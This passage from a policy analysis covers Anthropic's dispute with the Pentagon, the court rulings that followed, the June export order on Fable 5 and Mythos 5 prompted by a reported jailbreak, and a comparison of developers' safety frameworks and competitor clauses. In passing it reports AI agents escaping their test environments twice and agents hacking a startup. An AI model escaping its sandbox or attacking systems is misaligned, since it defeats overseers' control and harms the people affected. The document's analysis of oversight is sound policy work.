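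Advocates of cooperation also favour joint research on verification. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't improve the model, and each side is more likely to trust a method it helped develop. But inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and a dishonest partner could hide a flaw in the method that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

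Joint testing of models is riskier. Testers need techniques that draw out a model's full ability, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks. Tests for hacking or weapons skills may also require secret knowledge. Countries could work together more safely on tests for false or biased answers, but those matter less for preventing a catastrophe. Sharing computing power is riskier too, because a partner could use it to train dangerous models.

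Chip controls make joint work on verification more important, but also more difficult. If they push China towards its own chips, as Jeffrey Ding fears, inspectors will have to check hardware whose design one side wants to keep secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a method that would produce evidence of how a cluster uses its computing power without requiring the two sides to trust the same processors. American and Chinese engineers could develop and test such a method together without giving China any advanced chips.

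## Whether the company or the government decides what security requires

Treaties and inspections leave it to governments to set limits on AI. A developer that refuses a sale for the sake of security sets a limit by itself, and the argument from catastrophic stakes assumes that it is entitled to. This assumption can cover three different claims:

- A company may refuse to sell to a customer.
- A company may sell to a government on conditions that restrict how the government uses the product.
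- A company may settle policy for a whole country through its own choices.

Few people dispute that a business can usually choose its customers, as Anthropic did when it turned away Chinese-owned companies. Conditions that a company places on a government are more contentious, because a government, unlike a company, answers to voters. A company setting policy for a whole country is the hardest case to defend, but this can happen unintentionally if only one company can supply an important capability, because its terms of sale then affect the country much as a law would.

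### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. By January 2026 its terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two limits Anthropic insisted on keeping barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's involvement. Both were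 contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't see directly how the department used the model.

Neither limit was mainly about catastrophic risk. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) opposed mass surveillance because it threatened civil liberties. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and Amodei wrote that AI could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current models would make too many mistakes, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help improve them.

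The dispute has some connection to catastrophic risk, because a government that could watch everyone might become impossible to remove. Amodei had warned in January of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", but his February statement was about liberties and unreliable weapons, not extinction or loss of control. The dispute is therefore a good test of whether a company may set conditions, but not of whether catastrophic risk justifies putting security before commercial and diplomatic interests.

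On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. Using the Act would also have gone beyond the dispute over conditions, because Anthropic would have lost the right to refuse a sale at all.

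On February 27 President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and made the designation formal on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

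OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the February announcements, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. If those limits are firm, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it punished Anthropic for requesting. But in an internal memorandum that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon got from OpenAI what Anthropic withheld, and Anthropic's refusal did little to change what the military can do with AI.

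### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's refusal put at most $200 million of direct sales to the department at risk, but the company told the California court that the government's full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

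The argument from catastrophic stakes assumes that there is a maximum a security measure can cost. That maximum is much higher if a government can punish a company for refusing a sale, in addition to the revenue the company loses. A refusal that cost $2 billion would break even only if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by at least 1 in 4 million, and Anthropic did not present its two limits as protection against extinction.

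The actual loss was probably much smaller than Anthropic feared, because on March 26 the California court suspended the measures it was reviewing. Judges in Washington later noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The California judge, Rita Lin, gave little weight to similar evidence of growth because it came after she had intervened.

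### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Main cause of the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | The contract dispute |
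| Was Anthropic entitled to respond first? | Yes | No |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government's entire technical case was a four-page memorandum in which Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped this claim. Anthropic can't access or shut down a model after the department deploys it, and the department tests each new model before deployment. The government's remaining argument was that the department no longer trusted Anthropic. Lin found this hard to reconcile with officials' talks with the company about using its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy.

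Lin also wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling protects a company from retaliation for stating its conditions in public, but it doesn't oblige a government to accept them.

The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse military work the Pentagon considered authorized.

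This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memorandum, because buyers can't test a model in every situation they will face. But it applies to every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as questions about making bioweapons. National Law Review adds that the government could use the same reasoning against an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

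The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals judges noted that the department had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and had kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits. Lin thought the negotiations showed that officials did not really fear sabotage. Both courts may be partly right. The refusal started the dispute, but the language of Trump's and Hegseth's posts suggests that Anthropic's publicity made the punishment much harsher.

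The September 25 ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider. It argued that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on November 18, and the court has not yet said whether it will rehear the case.

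Michael said on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. In the same remarks, he complained that Anthropic forbids using its software to manage battlefields and develop weapons (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those bans would cover far more military work than the two limits in the court record, and he did not explain the difference.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

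The government wanted fewer restrictions on Claude in the Pentagon dispute, but in June it wanted more. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), this was the first export control on specific AI models.

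The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

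Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans, rather than sorting customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, advised companies to find every internal tool that might send requests to the models. Otherwise, some would lose a service they hadn't realized depended on Fable.

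According to Anthropic, the order made no exception for allies. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British citizens lost access along with everyone else. Any ally that had begun to rely on these models for cyber defence learned that the US government could cut off access in an evening.

Americans also regained access first. In late June the Commerce Department let about 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Bove (2026), in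 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak was accurate, its objection was reasonable, because withdrawing Fable removes little danger when rival models can find the same flaws. But Anthropic wanted its product back, and the public has only Anthropic's description of the evidence. The government had a fair reason for some secrecy, since officials can't safely publish instructions for getting around a safeguard. The focus on foreigners is harder to defend, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The Commerce Department probably chose export controls because it had no established procedure for withdrawing a model from everyone.

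Anthropic wrote that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". OpenAI made a similar complaint after the White House asked it to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

### Securitisation

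Many Chinese commentators thought Anthropic had brought the Pentagon dispute on itself. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed their articles and found several arguing that a company strengthens the state's claim to control AI when it presents AI as a matter of national security. Anthropic had warned Washington about China for years, as when Amodei compared chips with nuclear weapons. These commentators thought Anthropic had persuaded its government so well that the government now demanded full military access to its technology.

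The argument relies on a concept from international relations called securitisation. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars of the Copenhagen School developed it in the 1990s to explain how an issue comes to be handled outside ordinary politics. A person with some authority describes the issue as a threat to the survival of a nation or of something else that people value. If the audience agrees, it will accept exceptional measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Whether or not the threat is real, the person who described it can't control who uses those measures, or against whom.

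The Pentagon dispute fits this idea poorly. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to companies that had said far less about catastrophe. The department wanted Claude because it was useful. Some of the department's supporters later used Anthropic's warnings against the company. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned group cited the warnings in November when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case. But that was eight months after the designation, so it is not evidence of what caused the designation.

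The June order fits better. Anthropic had said that Fable 5 could cause "serious damage" if people misused it without its safeguards. Once Amazon reported a way around them, officials could justify an unprecedented measure mostly with the company's own words. But officials had been discussing the use of Mythos with Anthropic since the spring, and they asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities. They would probably have worried about Fable 5 even if Anthropic had marketed it as an ordinary coding tool.

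Anthropic's warnings therefore seem to have made government control easier to justify without being its main cause. If so, a developer can't avoid control by keeping quiet about the dangers, and its silence would leave software makers and the public less prepared.

The commentators also applied an American argument about China to the United States. Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers partly because Chinese law can compel them to help the state. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic in much the same way, which gives foreign customers a reason to distrust American AI. The comparison is limited because Anthropic could challenge its government in court, and it won one of its two cases. But that does little to reassure foreign customers who lost access to Fable overnight.

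### Elected authority and private vetoes

The government's best argument is that voters can remove it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations. Still, no commander should have to phone a company during an attack, and a military that faces such a rule has good reason to buy from another supplier.

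Governments also have secret intelligence. They may know that a foreign laboratory is about to match a model, or that a hostile state is already exploiting it, and either fact could change whether withholding the model makes sense. A developer without this knowledge could badly misjudge the replacement effect. Amodei concedes that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions.

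But the government was also a customer, so it had the same kind of conflict of interest as a developer that decides whether its own product is safe enough to sell. According to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. If Lin is right about retaliation, officials also used a security label to punish a critic, and other companies will find it harder to believe the next warning, even if it is sincere.

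Being elected gives a government a strong argument for deciding how to fight a war, but a weaker one for watching its own voters, because surveillance can make it harder for them to remove that government. American elections also give no voice to the roughly 96% of the world's people who live in other countries. They too would die in a global catastrophe, and neither Anthropic nor the US government can claim to speak for them.

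A refusal lowers the risk most when nobody else can supply what the developer withholds, but that is also when the developer comes closest to making national policy. When Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon's two uses, Hegseth could say that he had many other suppliers, so the company had no real veto. When it held back its first Mythos model in the spring, no rival had an equivalent, and Anthropic chose which organizations could repair their software first. It briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access, which lessened the problem, but Anthropic still made the choice.

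A developer in that position has a stronger claim to delay a release than to decide who gets access. A government that disagrees with the delay can negotiate, legislate or go to court while the model is still unreleased. It has far fewer options after a release, especially if the developer has published the weights.

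## How developers' safety frameworks treat the trade-off

Once a model is finished, its developer is under pressure to release it because customers are waiting and a rival may launch first. A safety framework lets the developer make part of the decision earlier. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, specifies the safeguard such a model needs, and promises to delay release if the safeguard isn't ready. It accepts the cost of a delay before it knows whether one will be needed. If the model would earn $100 million a month and the safeguard is three months late, keeping the promise costs $300 million.

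Such a promise is weaker than a contract because the company that made it usually decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough, and it can also rewrite the rules. It therefore matters a lot what the framework allows a developer to do when a rival doesn't wait.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. If Anthropic couldn't put the next level in place in time, it would pause.

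Anthropic's promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, traces how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, it might do so if another developer would soon pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could happen in an ordinary commercial race. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

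Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, but the stronger security that it thinks more dangerous models need is now only a recommendation.

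Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company would accept a burden if the others did but loses by accepting it alone. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is the replacement effect applied to a whole company. The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem.

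Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it could trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards. A company that can carry on regardless has less reason to hide the danger. But the admission then has much milder consequences for the company and may change nothing.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. But he thanks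 the company for saying so in advance.

The exception is only a partial defense against the charge. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but by Anthropic's own account nothing like that had happened, and Anthropic removed the rule instead of using the exception. It was entitled to remove the rule because the policy was voluntary and open to revision, but anyone who took a job or supported the company because of the promise has a fair complaint.

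Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause could have alarmed governments into acting, whereas a published report probably won't. They fear that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks by the time they wrote, will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting.

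One of their suggestions is that Anthropic promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, whatever its rivals do. This would involve little sacrifice. The collective action argument is no reason to refuse, because the promise wouldn't require Anthropic to stop development while others carried on.

### When Anthropic must delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Its Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", covers three situations:

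- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- **All its close rivals are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs.
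- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't have to delay.

A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help design new biological weapons but didn't cross that threshold would trigger neither duty to delay. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses, and policy recommendations for detecting the threat early.

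The two duties also leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic may then go ahead, because it has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. It may also go ahead when it can't tell which situation applies, which it expects to happen often. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and need a reason to lower them, but now starts from weaker ones and needs a reason to raise them. In a race where companies hide their work from each other, that change probably matters more than the wording of any single commitment.

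Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February, mostly in small ways. In April it added that it might pause even when Appendix A doesn't require it to, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The six-week delay to pretraining was a voluntary pause of this kind, unless Anthropic had privately concluded that it had a clear lead or that all its rivals were careful. Later in April, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

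In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons. It lowered the damage the weapons must be able to do, from far more than Covid-19 in version 3.0 to comparable to Covid-19 or worse. But it also raised the capability required of the model, which must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, rather than only give significant help.

The threshold for automated research has changed most. In February it was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July a developer could reach it either if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubled, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and further acceleration was likely. The new rate has to be double both what Anthropic would expect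 without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

Anthropic's estimates soon came very close to this threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, one of the two organizations that reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, saw the full report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

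On November 10, in an amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can be met by the overall trend before any released model meets it. Waiting for test results would have been worse, because tests reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But Zinner found no separate announcement, and Anthropic has redacted some of the forecasts that outsiders would need to check its judgment.

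Even so, the announcement probably doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. If Anthropic were about to build a highly capable model, it would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every close rival had contained the risk. OpenAI's models are too strong for Anthropic to show that no competitor is close. Anthropic could hardly have strong evidence that every close rival has contained the risk either, since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments twice in the summer and autumn.

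Whatever rivals do, the threshold requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, examine its models for signs of misalignment, and record all its critical development work so that AI can search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company takes at least some of these goals seriously. In February it set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal system as good at defeating its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to try. In October it announced that it had finished almost three months early. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is also considering revising the policy again to keep people in control of how it develops models.

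Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That fits Appendix A well, but it is too harsh on the reporting rules. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when a model poses a serious risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a report relies heavily on the argument that others would create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it.

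### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing route to such harm much easier, and the Critical level if it opens a new route.

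| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people |
| Self-improvement | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

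OpenAI can't release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must protect the model from theft during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As written, this is a stronger commitment than any Anthropic still makes unilaterally. But for self-improvement, it applies only when AI progress reaches roughly five times its earlier pace, compared with two times for Anthropic's threshold, although the two companies measure from different starting points.

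OpenAI's halt rule was tested in August 2026, when it seemed that the Astra model might already be Critical. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It cut back its work on Astra but did not halt it. OpenAI could defend this by saying that it had not yet classified the model as Critical. By the time it did, it had judged its safeguards sufficient. The rule led OpenAI to make a real sacrifice, but it also let the company, within a few weeks, write the standard and decide that it had met it.

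The April 2025 version also introduced a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer's safeguards depend on what rivals do. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
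- OpenAI must announce publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could permit this, but only if all three conditions hold.

The last condition is a sensible protection against a downward spiral. If two companies had the same clause, the more careful one could lower its safety standards almost to the other's level, but the less careful one couldn't use that change to justify lowering its own. The clause doesn't protect against a company without such a rule, which could keep lowering the standard that everyone else has to beat.

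OpenAI's framework also treats uncertainty differently from Anthropic's Appendix A. If OpenAI can't establish what a rival has done, it has to keep its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is uncertain. However, rivals can affect OpenAI's safeguards in a second, less noticeable way. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to that judgment, so the group could accept a weaker safeguard without anyone calling it an adjustment.

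In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It said it would strengthen monitoring and introduce safeguards earlier in development. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that affected work couldn't proceed until it met the new requirements, and that this would last "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). In November OpenAI added that it now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access. These changes address risks that arise inside the company, which the 2025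 version covered mainly at the Critical level.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google requires the remaining risk to be acceptable once a model reaches a critical capability level, which leaves a lot to the judgment of the people deciding. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, Google made the collective action argument a year before Anthropic did. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

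Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, starts from possible disasters rather than a model's abilities. Meta imagines ways somebody could cause a catastrophe through a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon, and asks how much its model would help. If the model would help significantly, Meta won't release it until safeguards reduce the risk. Meta stops development if the model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe and the company can't remove the danger.

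The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework can work as a competitor clause, because once a rival has released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer makes the attack possible for the first time. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in some of their thresholds by measuring against a fixed date. OpenAI's baseline is what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons assumes a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A rival's release can't change those thresholds, though it can still affect what the companies do once a model has crossed them.

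In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, SpaceXAI set numerical limits for releasing a model. It wanted the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of dangerous requests, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check numbers like these more easily than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize", and the limits don't depend on how rivals behave. But a precise limit can still be weak, since a model that lied in 49% of cases on MASK would pass.

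### Protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organization RAND, sets out five levels of security against theft, and most developers now use these levels or similar ones.

| Level | Protects the weights against |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
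| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky also says SL5 isn't currently possible. A developer that promised to stop until it could resist a determined superpower would be promising to stop for years. This is a practical reason for weak promises about theft, though it doesn't explain why a company can't promise SL4.

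Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once AI reaches the company's threshold for automated research. It says it has now met that threshold, but it has promised only ambitious security research, not to reach SL4. Its ASL-3 standard is lower, and in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that standard must stop, eight days before it first activated ASL-3 protections for a model. It explained that the main danger at that level was many users getting round a model's safeguards, which doesn't depend on an employee stealing the weights. The explanation is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a requirement just before it applies.

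The other companies promise different levels of security. Google's 2025 framework recommended SL2 for most of the dangerous abilities it covered, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it. OpenAI requires security controls that meet its own High standard during development. SpaceXAI aimed to stop motivated thieves who weren't working for a state. At its highest risk level, Meta promised protection against theft as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which could allow commercial interests to prevail over security. Theft matters less to Meta when it publishes a model's weights.

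Cooperation could make these requirements easier to meet. Anthropic says in its recommendation that developers who all accept a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. They would still have to guard against outsiders.

### The five frameworks compared

| Developer and version | Main trigger | Owed whatever rivals do | How rivals matter | Who decides | Outside review |
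|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with biological or chemical weapons, opportunities for sabotage, or automated research | ASL-3 protections, safety projects and risk reports | Duty to delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals are careful | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if rivals' risk is a major reason | Required if the trust asks, or for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model |
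| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in three areas | A halt at Critical until a standard exists | May lower safeguards on three conditions | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | When OpenAI thinks it is warranted and available |
| Google, 2026 | A critical capability level in one of four domains | A judgment on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Some safeguards might depend on others (2025 edition) | Internal governance bodies | At Google's discretion |
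| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help with a catastrophic attack | No release until the risk falls | A danger counts as critical only if the model "uniquely" enables it | Senior leaders | Outside experts help to identify threats |
| SpaceXAI, August 2025 | Too many dangerous or dishonest answers | Meeting numerical limits | Limits don't depend on rivals | Company staff | At the company's discretion |

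Under each of these frameworks, people inside the company can decide to go ahead. Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review, but a reviewer can only criticize the decision in public, not block it.

### Three months behind, with a rival releasing next week

Suppose a model crosses a threshold, its safeguard needs another three months, and a rival will release a similar model next week. Waiting would cost the developer $300 million.

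If the model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, Anthropic's obligations depend on how careful its rivals are, because the rival's planned release means Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead. If all its close rivals have contained the risk, Anthropic has to wait until it can match them, but it has no duty to wait if the one releasing next week is reckless. It would still have to explain the decision in its next risk report, though that might come months after the release. This follows from the collective action argument, but it means Anthropic is least constrained by its own rules when the industry is most dangerous.

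The case would be different if the missing safeguard were one against well-known biological weapons, because Anthropic promises ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Anthropic ought then to wait three months, although Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would actually pause if it couldn't keep such a promise. The second version of the policy would not necessarily have forced Anthropic to wait either, because the company could have used the exception that applied when a rival lacked equivalent safeguards.

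OpenAI can't lower its safeguards for a High model just because it expects a rival to be careless. It must first confirm what the rival has done, which would normally mean waiting for the rival's release and testing the product. Even then, OpenAI could release its own model early only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

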